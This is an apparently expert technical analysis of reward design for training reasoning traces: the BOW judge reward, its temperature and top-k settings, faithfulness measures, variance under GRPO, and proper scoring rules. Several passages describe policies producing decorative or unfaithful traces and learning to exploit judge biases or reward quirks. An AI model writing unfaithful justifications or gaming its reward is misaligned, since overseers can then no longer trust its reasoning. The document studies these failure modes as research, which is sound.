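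One of their measures is the causal importance of reasoning, or CIR. They cut a trace of T tokens after its first k tokens and make the model answer immediately. If p_k is the probability of its original answer at that point, then

CIR = (1/T) Σ_k JS(p_k, p_T)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal. A CIR near zero means the model's answer was in effect fixed before the reasoning began.

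Their other measure, sufficiency of reasoning (SR), resembles a trace-only judge. They remove the answer from the trace and give the rest to GPT-4o mini, once with the question and once without. SR is the fraction of cases where its two answers match.

CIR fell during training on 19 of the 40 tasks, and SR fell on 17. On 18 tasks, CIR ended below 0.1. To test whether the reasoning helped, Yu and colleagues trained separate models to answer without reasoning. On tasks where both measures ended below 0.15, these models were about five points more accurate on average than the ones that reasoned. Where either measure ended high, reasoning raised accuracy by 18 points. In one extreme case, Llama 3.2 3B learned to fill its trace for a number puzzle with "reasoning process here", the placeholder text from the prompt.

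This is good evidence that answer-only training can produce decorative traces, but it does not usually do so on hard problems. When Yu and colleagues trained on the most difficult level of the MATH competition problems, CIR rose from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42, while accuracy rose from 11% to 56%. On the puzzles, the two measures rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. As with the injected errors, the model seems to depend on its reasoning when it cannot do the task without it.

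Answer-only training can also produce useful traces if the model first learns to imitate worked solutions. Yu and colleagues tested this on eight tasks where CIR and SR were near zero, using solutions from o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. With 64 solutions per run, CIR ended around 0.4 and SR around 0.65, compared with about 0.05 and less than 0.1, respectively, without the solutions. Accuracy also improved when they used enough solutions.

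When they added SR to the reward for a correct answer, both SR and CIR rose, and accuracy stayed about the same. To check whether the model was just copying the question into its trace, they rescored the traces after removing any paraphrase of the question, and SR had still improved. BOW could use the same check to measure how much of its reward comes from quoted context.

However, SR does not require the reasoning to be right, because it only compares two answers from the same verifier. In one sample from the SR runs, the trace counts ten swaps for each of two possible solutions and then concludes that the answer is −1. BOW's judge reward is better in this respect, since a trace that clearly points to the wrong word earns little.

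### Sufficiency and faithfulness

A trace-only reward measures whether a trace is sufficient for a reader to predict the word, but not whether it is faithful, meaning that it shows how the policy reached its own prediction. Viteri and colleagues acknowledge that, with their method, the model could work out the answer while reading the question and then write a justification. They think this is unlikely in practice, but they do not claim that their traces are fully faithful.

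The same could happen in BOW. After "I put on a pair of", the policy might predict "socks" only because the phrase and the word often occur together, then write a trace about the mother's gift because such a trace raises the judge's probability for "socks". The judge would give "socks" the same probability whether or not the gift influenced the policy's prediction. This matters a great deal to someone reading the trace to find out whether the policy relies on shallow associations, though it hardly matters for improving the judge's predictions.

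During BOW training, the judge makes the prediction, so the trace has to contain whatever earns the reward. On the general reasoning benchmarks, however, the trained policy sees the question, reasons step by step and chooses the answer itself. The BOW reward doesn't measure whether that choice depends on the reasoning, so a policy could write excellent traces for the judge and still ignore its own reasoning when it answers. The results with the SR reward are mildly encouraging, since training for sufficiency also raised CIR, but in those runs the model was also rewarded for its own answers. Measuring CIR on these benchmarks before and after BOW training would be a fairly easy way to find out whether the benefit carries over.

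## Computing the reward: temperature, top-k and zeros

After reading a trace, the judge outputs one logit for every token in its vocabulary, which for Llama 3.1 has 128,256 entries. The simplest reward would be the gold token's ordinary softmax probability. Shen and colleagues change that probability in two ways before they use it. They flatten the judge's distribution with a temperature of 5, and they pay nothing for a gold token outside the judge's 100 most probable tokens. The computation for one trace is:

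1. Give the trace to the judge and take its logits for the token after "Next Word:".
2. Divide every logit by T = 5.
3. Find the k = 100 tokens with the largest logits.
4. Convert the divided logits into probabilities with the softmax.
5. If the gold token is among the 100, the reward is its probability. If not, the reward is 0.

The judge never samples a word, so the reward is deterministic once the policy has written the trace. However, step 4 is ambiguous because the softmax could run over the whole vocabulary or only over the 100 tokens from step 3, and the two versions give very different numbers.

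### What the temperature does

Dividing the logits by T has the same effect as raising every probability to the power 1/T and then rescaling so that the total is 1 again:

P_T(w) = P(w)^(1/T) / Σ_v P(v)^(1/T)

At T = 1, the distribution is unchanged. As T approaches 0, the probability of the most probable token approaches 1, and as T grows, the distribution approaches a uniform one. At T = 5, the ratio between any two tokens' probabilities shrinks to its fifth root. In the fruit example, the judge gave "pear" a probability of 0.2 and "grape" 0.01, so flattening reduces their ratio from 20 to about 1.8. The order of the tokens stays the same, so the top 100 are the same tokens before and after.

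Shen and colleagues explain the temperature only by saying that they want a "smooth numerical distribution". It probably helps most with traces that make the gold token more likely without making it the judge's first choice. Suppose three traces lead the judge to give the gold token probabilities of 0.80, 0.01 and 0.001. The second trace makes the gold token ten times as likely as the third does, but if the reward is the ordinary probability, the second trace is only 1% of the way from the lowest reward to the highest. Raising the probabilities to the power 1/5 puts it 21% of the way up, and taking logarithms would put it 34% of the way up.

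A high temperature therefore moves the reward part of the way from a probability toward a log-probability. The reason is that

p^(1/T) = exp(ln p / T) ≈ 1 + ln p / T

when T is large compared with the size of ln p. At T = 5 the approximation is rough for improbable tokens, which is why the second trace ends up between the two extremes.

Flattening also shrinks the difference in reward between an informative trace and a vague one. In the story about the mother's gift, mentioning the gift raised the average reward from 0.50 to 0.68. If the judge considers just the two items of clothing, a temperature of 5 turns its 0.8 for the gift into 0.57, and the average reward for mentioning it falls to 0.54. The informative trace still gets a higher average reward, but by 0.04 instead of 0.18. The group-relative advantage reduces the effect of this shrinkage by rescaling the rewards within each group.

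### A toy case

Suppose the judge gives one of its 128,256 tokens a probability of 0.80, nine tokens 0.01 each and ninety tokens 0.001 each. These 100 tokens have a combined probability of 0.98. The other 128,156 tokens share the remaining 0.02 equally, at about 0.00000016 each.

Raising these numbers to the power 1/5 gives the third column below. The last two columns show the reward if the gold token has that rank, depending on where the softmax runs:

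| Rank of the gold token | Judge's probability | Power 1/5 | Reward, softmax over the top 100 | Reward, softmax over all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.956 | 0.035 | 0.00017 |
| 2 to 10 | 0.01 | 0.398 | 0.015 | 0.00007 |
| 11 to 100 | 0.001 | 0.251 | 0.009 | 0.00004 |
| 101 and beyond | 0.00000016 | 0.044 | 0 | 0 |

For the first version, the values of the top 100 tokens add up to

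0.956 + 9 × 0.398 + 90 × 0.251 ≈ 27.1

and dividing by this sum gives 0.956 / 27.1 ≈ 0.035 for the top token. This division is called renormalization, because it makes the probabilities of the remaining tokens add up to 1 again. A ratio of 800 to 1 between the first token and the hundredth has become 3.8 to 1.

In the second version, the sum also includes the 128,156 tokens in the tail. Each contributes only 0.044, but together they contribute about 5,577, or 99.5% of the total. The temperature has therefore raised their combined probability from 2% to 99.5%. The top token's reward drops to 0.00017, although the judge gave it a probability of 0.8.

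The toy case is fairly realistic for the top-ranked tokens. For the dizzy marathon runner, Llama gave "water" a probability of 0.7575 and "energy", at rank 16, only 0.0007. Later tokens can't be higher than that, while the toy case stays at 0.001 until rank 100. With renormalization, "water" would therefore get a reward of at least 0.036, slightly more than the toy case's top token. Rewards stay small even when the judge is almost certain. If it gave the gold token 0.9995 and spread the rest evenly over the other 99 tokens, the reward would be only about 0.10.

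### Whether BOW renormalizes

Shen and colleagues don't state which version they used. They describe the reward as the gold token's probability in the judge's distribution when that token is in the top 100, and they don't mention renormalization. Taken literally, their description suggests a softmax over the whole vocabulary. But code for generating text normally renormalizes after truncation. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) gives the conventional order as temperature, top-k truncation, any further truncation and then renormalization. A team that reused such code would get the first version by default. The latest version of the BOW paper links to a code repository that should show how they computed the reward, but a search found no public copy.

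The choice of sum affects the group-relative advantages because each trace gives the judge a different distribution, so the two sums differ from trace to trace. Dividing the rewards of all five traces in a group by the same number would leave the advantages unchanged. When the softmax runs over the whole vocabulary, the sum depends almost entirely on the tail.

Suppose trace A leads the judge to produce the toy distribution, with the gold token at 0.80. Under trace B, the judge gives the gold token 0.40, one wrong token 0.428, eight tokens 0.01 each and ninety tokens 0.001 each. That leaves 0.002 for the tail, a tenth of its share under trace A.

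| | Trace A | Trace B |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's probability for the gold token | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Total probability of the tail | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| Reward, softmax over the top 100 | 0.0352 | 0.0303 |
| Reward, softmax over all tokens | 0.00017 | 0.00023 |

Trace A is clearly better, and with renormalization it gets the higher reward. Without renormalization, trace B's reward is 38% higher, although the judge gave the gold token half as much probability and gave a wrong word more. The policy would learn to write text that lowers the judge's total probability for 128,000 irrelevant tokens. The numbers are invented, and tail probabilities may vary less than this between five traces for the same context. Still, at T = 5, doubling the gold token's probability multiplies its own term by only 1.15, so a modest change in the tail can easily outweigh it. Anyone implementing the reward should renormalize,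 whether or not BOW did.

Renormalization reduces this problem but does not remove it, because the reward still depends on how the judge divides the remaining probability among the other 99 tokens. If the gold token has 0.80, one rival has 0.19 and the remaining 98 have 0.0001 each, the reward is 0.056. In the toy case the reward is only 0.035, although the gold token has the same probability.

### The edge at rank 100

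In the toy case, a gold token at rank 100 earns 0.009 and one at rank 101 earns nothing. Graded rewards are meant to avoid such jumps. Shen and colleagues argue that their soft reward gives partial credit before a trace identifies the exact word, provided the judge gives the gold token some probability. Without truncation, this condition would always hold, because a softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero. But BOW's cutoff sets the probability to zero for more than 99.9% of the vocabulary. A trace that raises the gold token from rank 50,000 to rank 101 earns 0, the same as a trace that leaves it at rank 50,000.

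The toy case makes the top-k cutoff look more reasonable than it usually is, because the judge's probability also drops sharply there, from 0.001 to 0.00000016. Real distributions tend to decline smoothly, so the tokens ranked 100 and 101 would have almost the same probability. A trivial difference in wording could move the gold token across the cutoff.

The temperature determines how much the edge matters. The reward just inside the cutoff, as a fraction of the reward for the top token, is

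(p_k / p₁)^(1/T)

where p₁ and p_k are the judge's original probabilities for ranks 1 and k. The toy distribution gives these rewards with renormalization:

| Setting | Rank 1 | Ranks 2 to 10 | Last rank inside the cutoff | Last rank as a share of rank 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1, top 100 | 0.816 | 0.010 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| T = 2, top 100 | 0.193 | 0.022 | 0.007 | 3.5% |
| T = 2, top 50 | 0.292 | 0.033 | 0.010 | 3.5% |
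| T = 5, top 100 | 0.035 | 0.015 | 0.009 | 26% |
| T = 5, top 50 | 0.066 | 0.027 | 0.017 | 26% |

Raising the temperature gives more credit to moderately good traces, but it also makes the drop in reward at the cutoff larger. At T = 1 the drop is tiny, because a token at rank 100 gets almost no reward anyway. At T = 5 a token at that rank gets a quarter of the top reward. If T grew without limit, every token inside the cutoff would get 1/k and every token outside would get 0. The soft reward would then be another right-or-wrong rule, based only on whether the gold token is in the top 100.

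Increasing k lowers the edge by moving it to less probable tokens, but the edge falls slowly when T is high. To halve it, the last token inside the cutoff has to be 2⁵ = 32 times less probable at T = 5, but only 4 times less probable at T = 2. A larger k also adds terms to the sum, which lowers all the rewards together.

Decreasing k has the opposite effects and produces more zeros. With top-50 truncation in the toy case, the cutoff falls among the ninety equally probable tokens. The software's tie-breaking method determines which forty of them get a reward, and the other fifty get nothing.

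A fixed k is also a poor fit for a judge whose uncertainty varies so much. Aboulalaâ makes this criticism of top-k truncation in text generation. After "The capital of France is", a fixed k keeps many implausible words, and after "The story begins with" it can exclude good ones. Excluding good words is the worse problem for BOW. For the context "I", the ideal trace describes only a broad class of verbs. If a judge followed that description and spread its probability evenly over 1,000 verbs, only 100 of them could earn a reward, so an excellent trace would get 0 nine times out of ten.

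### Reasons to keep the zeros

The best argument for truncation is that tail probabilities may be mostly noise. Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, explain why. Training penalizes a model by −log P for each observed word, and this penalty approaches infinity as P approaches zero. Since a model can't know every word that might turn up, it does better to leave a little probability on everything. They therefore treat its distribution as a mixture:

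P_model = λ · P_true + (1 − λ) · Q

P_true is the real distribution of next words, and Q is a nearly uniform distribution over the vocabulary. If λ is at least 0.8, the paper's example value, a word that could never come next has a probability of at most about 0.2 divided by the vocabulary size, or roughly 0.0000016 for Llama 3.1.

The toy case's tail tokens are below this limit, so their probabilities could come entirely from Q and carry no information about the trace. Without truncation, a temperature of 5 would magnify these probabilities, giving a tail token about 4.6% of the top token's reward, and random variation in the tail would look like a difference in quality. This is worst when the gold token is in the tail for all five traces, because group normalization would scale the noise up to the usual size. If truncation sets all five rewards to zero, the group produces no update.

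However, the same limit suggests that a cutoff at rank 100 is often too strict. A probability of 0.001 is more than 600 times the limit, so by this reasoning it reflects real information from the judge. If the probability at rank 100 is still near 0.001, the next few hundred tokens probably contain real information too. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that the mixture is an idealization, but the gap is so large that the limit could be far too low without changing this conclusion.

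Their argument is also about generating text, where a bad tail token does much more harm. In Aboulalaâ's example, the tail has 3% of the probability at each step. Over 500 tokens, the model is almost certain to sample from it at least once, and everything it writes afterwards depends on that mistake. BOW's judge computes probabilities for a single token and never samples one, so errors cannot accumulate this way. Hewitt and colleagues themselves distinguish generation from scoring, in which a model should give even poor outputs some probability so that it can rank them. The judge is scoring, and much of its work is ranking poor traces, especially early in training.

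A cutoff that adapts to the judge's uncertainty would keep much of the protection against noise. The best-known, top-p truncation, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, but it works badly when the judge puts nearly all its probability on one word. Hewitt and colleagues found that GPT-2 gave "Trump" so much probability after "Donald" that top-p truncation at 0.95 removed every other word. In the marathon example, Qwen gave "water" 0.9995, so the same rule would leave only "water" and the reward would be 1 for "water" and 0 for anything else, as in hard matching.

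Hewitt and colleagues' own method, η-sampling, seems better suited to the purpose. It keeps every token whose probability is greater than

η = min(ε, √ε · exp(−h))

where h is the entropy of the distribution and ε is about 0.0009. The toy distribution has an entropy of 1.53, so the threshold is 0.0009 and the rule keeps the same 100 tokens as BOW. For the 1,000 equally likely verbs, the entropy is 6.9 and the threshold falls to 0.00003, so the rule keeps them all. There is still an edge, but it is less likely to exclude words that the trace really supports. Their tests covered only text generation, so its value for a judge reward is a guess.

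### Getting the probabilities out of the judge

Convenience may also explain the cutoff. Teams usually run a judge with a serving engine, a program that handles many requests to a model efficiently. vLLM, a popular open-source engine that Shen and colleagues used in their evaluations, can return the log-probabilities of a chosen number of top tokens. If the gold token is not among them, the output has no value for it. An answer in *How to obtain the logprob of a specified token in a step?*, a thread on vLLM's user forum, suggests filling the gap with a very low default such as −100, which is effectively zero as a probability.

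This isn't necessary in current versions of vLLM, where the sampler can return log-probabilities for the entire vocabulary or for particular tokens named in the request. Returning the entire vocabulary takes about half a megabyte per trace, compared with less than a kilobyte for a list of 100 tokens. Returning only named tokens takes much less data, but when a request includes both named tokens and a top list, vLLM returns only the named tokens. A program would then have the gold token's probability but not the other 99 values it needs for renormalization.

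This suggests a simpler reward that skips both the cutoff and the sum:

r = P_judge(gold token | trace)^(1/5)

It requires only the gold token's ordinary probability. In the comparison above, trace A would earn 0.956 and trace B 0.833, which is the right order, and changes among the other tokens would matter only if they changed the gold token's own probability. The disadvantage is that noise in the tail would affect the reward again. Setting the reward to 0 when the original probability is below a small threshold would remove most of that noise, and this cutoff would be much lower than BOW's.

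The temperature is easier to get wrong than the cutoff. By default, vLLM now returns log-probabilities from the model's raw output, before it applies the temperature. The older engine, called V0, returned them afterwards. The same request can therefore produce different rewards after an upgrade, with no error message. For the top token in the toy case, the possibilities are:

- With the default setting, a request for T = 5 returns a probability of 0.80, as though the temperature were 1.
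- With the "processed" setting and T = 5, but no top-k truncation in the sampler, it returns 0.00017. Asking for a list of 100 log-probabilities does not count as truncation, because it only limits how many values the engine reports.
- With the "processed" setting, T = 5 and top-k truncation at 100, it returns 0.035.

The safest method is probably to request the 100 raw log-probabilities, then divide them by 5 and apply a softmax in the training code. This also gives 0.035. The original logits aren't needed, because every token's log-probability differs from its logit by the same constant, which the softmax cancels. The three results are so far apart that printing a few rewards for traces that clearly name the gold word is enough to catch a mistake.

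### The test with T = 2 and the top 50

Shen and colleagues tried one other combination of settings, a temperature of 2 with the top 50 tokens. It raised the average over their ten reasoning benchmarks by 1.20 points compared with the default, whereas changing the judge added at most 0.87 points.

More than half of the average gain comes from one benchmark, WinoGrande, in which the model decides which of two nouns fits a gap in a sentence. The WinoGrande score rose by 6.47 points, which adds 0.65 to the average over ten benchmarks. The mean gain on the other nine was about 0.6 points. WinoGrande's usual evaluation set has 1,267 questions, so the model answered about 82 more correctly. That is too many to attribute to luck in answering, but another training run with a different random seed might not reproduce the increase. WinoGrande also seems unusually sensitive to training. BOW-Reg raised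 Qwen's score on it by 6.48 points over the untrained model, but Llama's by only 0.16.

Both settings changed at once, so it is unclear which one helped. In the toy case, moving from T = 5 with the top 100 to T = 2 with the top 50 lowers the reward for the last token inside the cutoff from 26% of the top reward to 3.5%. Halving k creates more zeros, but each matters less because a token just inside the cutoff now earns little too. One possible explanation is therefore that the lower temperature was responsible, in which case T = 2 with the top 100 might have done even better. It is equally possible that the smaller k helped by removing noise, or that the default would have won with another seed.

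The comparison does show that the default settings are not a carefully tuned optimum, and that the method doesn't need flattening as strong as T = 5. A new project could reasonably start with T = 2 and choose k after checking how often the gold token falls outside the top k. Training with each combination of T = 2 or 5 and k = 50 or 100 could separate the effects of temperature and cutoff. One BOW-Core run with Qwen takes about 36 GPU-hours on NVIDIA H200s, so three seeds for each of the four combinations would need roughly 430 GPU-hours.

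## How soft and hard rewards act on the policy gradient

A soft reward, the probability of the gold word, is the average of a hard reward over many guesses, so it can update the policy in the same direction with much less noise. But like a hard reward, it favors committing to the most likely word even when other words are plausible.

### The probability as an average hard reward

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, start from ordinary hard-match training, in which a model writes a trace τ for a context C and then samples an answer ŷ. If 1{ŷ = y} is the hard-match reward for a reference answer y, its average over all the answers that the model might sample after a given trace is

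E[1{ŷ = y}] = Σ_ŷ π(ŷ | C, τ) · 1{ŷ = y} = π(y | C, τ)

Every term with a wrong answer is zero, which leaves the probability of the right one. Their method, VeriFree, skips the sampling. It places the reference answer after the trace and uses the model's probability for it as the reward. If a trace about the fruit lunch gives the model a 20% chance of answering "pears", the trace earns 0.2 every time, instead of 1 in a fifth of the attempts and 0 in the rest. The gradient becomes

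∇J = E[ π(y | C, τ) · (∇ log π(τ | C) + ∇ log π(y | C, τ)) ]

As in hard-match training, one term of the policy gradient trains the trace and the other trains the answer. The answer term gives more weight to traces that already make the reference answer likely.

This equivalence requires that only one string counts as correct. That is a restriction in mathematics, where "8/5" and "1.6" may both be right. Zhou and colleagues got slightly better results when they accepted several equivalent answers. Next-word training easily meets the requirement, because a hard-match reward on the first token accepts only the gold token.

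The equivalence also requires the same model to write the trace and give the answer, but in BOW a separate judge gives the answer. P_judge(gold token | τ) is the average hard reward that the judge, rather than the policy, would earn by guessing a word from the trace. Suppose that after a trace the policy gives the correct word, "pears", a probability of 0.6, while the judge, which hasn't seen the context, gives it 0.2. Hard-match training would reward the trace with 0.6 on average, and BOW would reward it with 0.2. The two methods can also rank traces differently, because a terse note such as "remember the gift" might help a policy that can look back at the story but be almost useless to the judge.

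Since the judge's weights never change, BOW's gradient also has no term for the answer:

∇J = E[ P_judge(y | τ) · ∇ log π(τ | C) ]

BOW and its hard-match baseline therefore differ in both objective and amount of noise, so lower variance alone cannot explain a gap between their results.

The same interpretation covers the temperature and the top-k cutoff. With renormalization, BOW's reward is the rate at which a judge would guess the correct word if it sampled at a temperature of 5 from its 100 most probable tokens. In the earlier toy case, such a judge would guess the top token only 3.5% of the time, although the token's probability was 0.80 before flattening. Single guesses from such a flat distribution would be almost useless as rewards. BOW can use this distribution only because it computes the average over guesses exactly.

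### Less variance and fewer silent groups

Suppose that half of a policy's traces give the gold word a probability of 0.1 and the other half give it 0.3. The overall hit rate is 0.2, so a hard reward has a variance of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The law of total variance splits this into two parts:

0.16 = 0.15 + 0.01

The 0.15 is the average of 0.1 × 0.9 and 0.3 × 0.7, and comes from randomness in sampling the answer. The 0.01 comes from the difference between the traces, which is the only part that training can use. A soft reward has only the 0.01 of variance.

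If the policy writes one trace of each kind, the better trace gets the higher hard reward 27% of the time, the worse one does 7% of the time, and the two tie the remaining 66%. The soft reward is always higher for the better trace. It would take 15 guesses per trace to reduce the noise in the average hard reward to the size of the real difference between the traces.

Zhou and colleagues prove the corresponding result for the whole gradient. Averaging the hard-match estimate over the possible answers, with the trace held fixed, gives exactly the VeriFree estimate. By the law of total variance, the variance of the hard-match estimate is therefore the variance of the VeriFree estimate plus a term that can't be negative. Statisticians call this averaging Rao-Blackwellization. The reduction in variance isn't guaranteed to be large. It would be small if every trace made the right answer either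 nearly certain or nearly impossible, because sampling the answer would then add little randomness.

The practical benefit is less clear. When Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base, VeriFree reached a given accuracy on the MMLU-Pro knowledge test in fewer steps than training with a verifier model that marked answers right or wrong. VeriFree finished at 67.2%, compared with 65.9% for the verifier run. The scores were 63.5% and 63.0% with the 4-billion-parameter model, and 46.9% and 47.0% with the 1.7-billion-parameter model. The verifier runs also had penalties for format and answer length, so these small differences are weak evidence about variance.

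*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) compares the two rewards more cleanly, using the same algorithm for both and 32 traces per group. On the MATH competition problems, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model answered 41.4% of questions correctly after either kind of training, when it sampled its answers. A Qwen model of the same size reached 55.4% with the hard reward and 53.3% with the probability. The scores should be similar, because the two rewards are equal on average. Averaging over 32 traces also removes much of the noise before the update, which leaves less for the soft reward to remove. The soft reward should help more in groups of five, like BOW's.

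Small groups have a further problem with hard rewards. If all the traces in a group miss, or all of them hit, the rewards are equal and the group teaches the policy nothing. With a hit rate of p and G traces, the chance of such a silent group is (1 − p)^G + p^G:

| Hit rate | Silent groups, 5 traces | Silent groups, 32 traces |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 72% |
| 5% | 77% | 19% |
| 20% | 33% | under 0.1% |
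| 50% | 6% | under 0.1% |
| 90% | 59% | 3% |

At a hit rate of 5%, more than three quarters of the computation for groups of five is wasted. The true share is probably higher, because the table assumes that all contexts are equally hard. If half of them had a hit rate of zero and the other half had a hit rate of 10%, the overall rate would still be 5%, but 80% of the groups would produce no gradient.

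With a soft reward, five traces that all fail to identify the gold word can still receive different rewards, say 0.03, 0.04, 0.05, 0.06 and 0.07, so they can be ranked. BOW's cutoff removes this learning signal only when the gold token is outside the judge's top 100 for all five.

Groups with no hit slow down hard-match training. But if the advantage is just the reward minus the group mean, the average update still points in the right direction, because the occasional groups with a hit make up for the rest.

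### How group normalization treats small differences

GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation. Shen and colleagues find this useful because the size of the reward depends on the context. When many next words are plausible, even an excellent trace gets a small reward, so without the division a few predictable contexts would dominate the update.

Dividing by the standard deviation amplifies small differences between rewards, whether or not they are meaningful. Consider five traces with rewards of 0.0498, 0.0499, 0.0500, 0.0501 and 0.0502. The mean is 0.0500 and the standard deviation is about 0.00014, so the advantages are roughly −1.41, −0.71, 0, 0.71 and 1.41. The five traces in the first fruit example had the same advantages, but their rewards ranged from 0 to 0.20. The policy gets an equally strong push in both cases, although the judge's rewards barely differ in this one.

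Differences this small may come from rounding. Many systems run models in a 16-bit number format called bfloat16, in which a logit near 20 can change only in steps of 0.125. At a temperature of 5, one step changes the token's weight by about 2.5%, while rewards from 0.0498 to 0.0502 span 0.8%. Incidental wording can also easily cause differences this small. Groups with such similar rewards may become common if the rewards of different traces converge during training.

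A hard reward also amplifies noise. If one trace in five hits by luck, its advantage is 2 and each of the others gets −0.5. But the lucky traces differ each time, so these errors mostly average out. A judge's biases may not, because they can push in the same direction every time. If the judge gives slightly higher probabilities after traces that end with a list, it will do so in thousands of groups, and normalization will turn each slight difference into a full-sized update. The policy could then learn to write lists regardless of their content.

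The usual GRPO formula already includes a simple safeguard because, as *Uncalibrated Reasoning* notes, it divides by std(r) + ε. The constant ε prevents division by zero, so programmers normally make it tiny. Setting it to 0.001 would cut the largest advantage in the example from 1.41 to about 0.18, while advantages in a group with a standard deviation of 0.005 would keep 83% of their usual size. The right value depends on the reward settings, and one could estimate it by rewording a few traces without changing their meaning and measuring how much the reward changes.

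A temperature of 5 can reduce the rewards from 0.8 to 0.035, but the updates don't get smaller because normalization cancels any uniform shrinking. The temperature affects training mainly by changing the relative spacing of the rewards.

The three traces from the discussion of temperature show this effect. They gave the gold token probabilities of 0.80, 0.01 and 0.001. If they form a group of their own, and the reward is the probability raised to the power 1/T, the advantages are:

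| Reward | Trace at 0.80 | Trace at 0.01 | Trace at 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1 | 1.41 | −0.70 | −0.72 |
| T = 2 | 1.41 | −0.62 | −0.79 |
| T = 5 | 1.39 | −0.45 | −0.94 |
| Logarithm | 1.33 | −0.25 | −1.08 |

The best trace gets almost the same advantage in every row, but the advantages of the other two change with T. At T = 1, the update discourages them about equally. At T = 5, it discourages the worse one twice as strongly as the other.

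### Why a linear reward favors commitment

In the story about Mary, who works in a hospital, both "nurse" and "doctor" fit. Suppose that the next word in such texts is "nurse" 60% of the time and "doctor" 40% of the time. If a trace leads the judge to give "nurse" a probability of p and "doctor" the rest, the average reward is

0.6p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.2p

An honest trace, with p = 0.6, earns an expected reward of 0.52, while a trace that makes the judge certain of "nurse" earns 0.60. The expected reward keeps rising with p, so the policy never gains by leaving some probability on "doctor".

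Forecasters have known about this problem for decades. A scoring rule assigns a number S to a forecast once the outcome is known. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) write S(P, Q) for the average score of the forecast P when the outcomes really follow Q. A rule is proper if

S(Q, Q) ≥ S(P, Q)

for every P and Q, so that no other forecast beats the honest one. It is strictly proper if every other forecast does worse. The linear score, which is simply the probability of what happened, is improper "despite its intuitive appeal". It encourages forecasters to exaggerate the probability of the likeliest outcome, as the statistician Robert Winkler had noted in 1969.

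Brehmer and Gneiting (2018) show in *Properization* that with two possible outcomes, the best forecast under a linear score puts all its probability on the more likely one. A forecaster who always does this scores 1 when right and 0 when wrong, which is the hard-match rule. A policy that fully optimized a linear judge reward would therefore lead the judge to a single word, even though the reward was meant to credit descriptions of several possible words.

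Hard matching doesn't encourage honest probabilities either if the policy samples its answer, because the average reward is then linear in the policy's own probabilities. Scoring only the judge's top word would at least neither reward nor penalize extra confidence. Any trace that made "nurse" the top word would earn 0.60 on average, whether the judge gave it 51% or 99%, so this rule is proper but not strictly proper.

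A logarithmic reward reverses the preference. Its average is 0.6 ln p + 0.4 ln(1 − p), which is highest where 0.6/p = 0.4/(1 − p), at p = 0.6. The following table compares the honest trace with one that makes the judge 99% sure of "nurse":

| Reward | Honest trace (60%) | Committed trace (99%) | Best p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, T = 1 | 0.520 | 0.598 | 1 |
| Linear, T = 2 | 0.510 | 0.582 | 1 |
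| Linear, T = 5 | 0.504 | 0.543 | 1 |
| Logarithm | −0.67 | −1.85 | 0.60 |
| P^(1/5), no renormalization | 0.875 | 0.758 | 0.62 |
| Quadratic | 0.52 | 0.22 | 0.60 |

Raising the temperature from 1 to 5 halves the advantage of the committed trace, from 0.078 to 0.039, but never reverses it. A higher temperature replaces p with a less extreme number f, and the average reward is 0.4 + 0.2f. Since f still rises with p, a more committed trace always gets a higher average reward. Complete certainty would give an average reward of 0.60 at any temperature, although a softmax never reaches complete certainty.

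Without renormalization, the reward is simply P^(1/5), which is highest at p = 0.62, close to the true probability. The fifth root is very steep near zero, so pushing the probability of "doctor" toward zero loses more reward on "doctor" than it gains on "nurse". Renormalization removes this protection by rescaling the flattened probabilities to add up to 1. The protection is a better reason than convenience to use the simpler reward.

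The best p under this reward is still slightly too high, and other formulas of the same kind would have similar errors. Gneiting and Raftery cite a 1979 result by José Bernardo that, under some regularity conditions, a proper score that uses only the probability of the actual outcome must be a logarithm, apart from scaling and a term that doesn't depend on the forecast.

The quadratic reward in the table avoids this limit because it uses the rest of the distribution as well:

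r = 2 · P(gold token) − Σ_w P(w)²

This is the Brier score, a standard measure in weather forecasting, without a constant term. It is strictly proper and stays between −1 and 1, whereas the logarithm falls without limit as the probability approaches zero. The judge already computes the whole distribution, and the most probable tokens contribute nearly all of the sum, so the reward would take little extra compute.

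This analysis is harder to apply to BOW because the policy writes text and can't set the judge's probabilities directly. A judge that reads "probably a nurse, possibly a doctor" might give "nurse" 90%. If the correct probability were 60%, a strictly proper reward would favor wording that brought the judge down to that figure, even if it overstated the case for "doctor". The reward therefore encourages calibrated predictions from the judge without necessarily making the trace honest.

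Whether honest probabilities matter depends on the purpose of training. Shen and colleagues want neutral descriptions of the plausible words, and the linear reward works against that goal, which is one reason to add the penalty in BOW-Reg. For benchmarks with a single right answer, committing to one answer may do no harm. Kwiatkowski and colleagues suggest that probability rewards produce sharper predictions than logarithmic rewards do.

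### Why a logarithm alone is not enough

Switching to a logarithmic reward would not make BOW honest if it kept dividing by the standard deviation. Take a group that contains only the honest trace and the committed one. When the gold word is "nurse", the committed trace has the higher reward, and when it is "doctor", the honest trace does. In a group of two, normalization turns any difference into advantages of 1 and −1. The committed trace therefore gets 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average, whatever the reward:

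| Reward | Committed trace's average advantage, mean subtracted | Same, also divided by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, T = 1 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Linear, T = 5 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Logarithm | −0.59 | 0.20 |

The logarithm discourages commitment by heavily penalizing confident mistakes. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels that penalty, because the groups in which the committed trace gets such a low reward also have the largest spread of rewards.

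*Uncalibrated Reasoning* found the same thing in experiments. In a simulation with 20 categories of yes-or-no question, each category had its own hidden rate of "yes". A minimal model output a probability of "yes" between 1% and 99%, and its reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave the actual answer. With the usual GRPO advantages, it learned to output 99% for every category with a rate above one half and 1% for every category below. Removing the division by the standard deviation reduced its average calibration error from 0.239 to 0.002.

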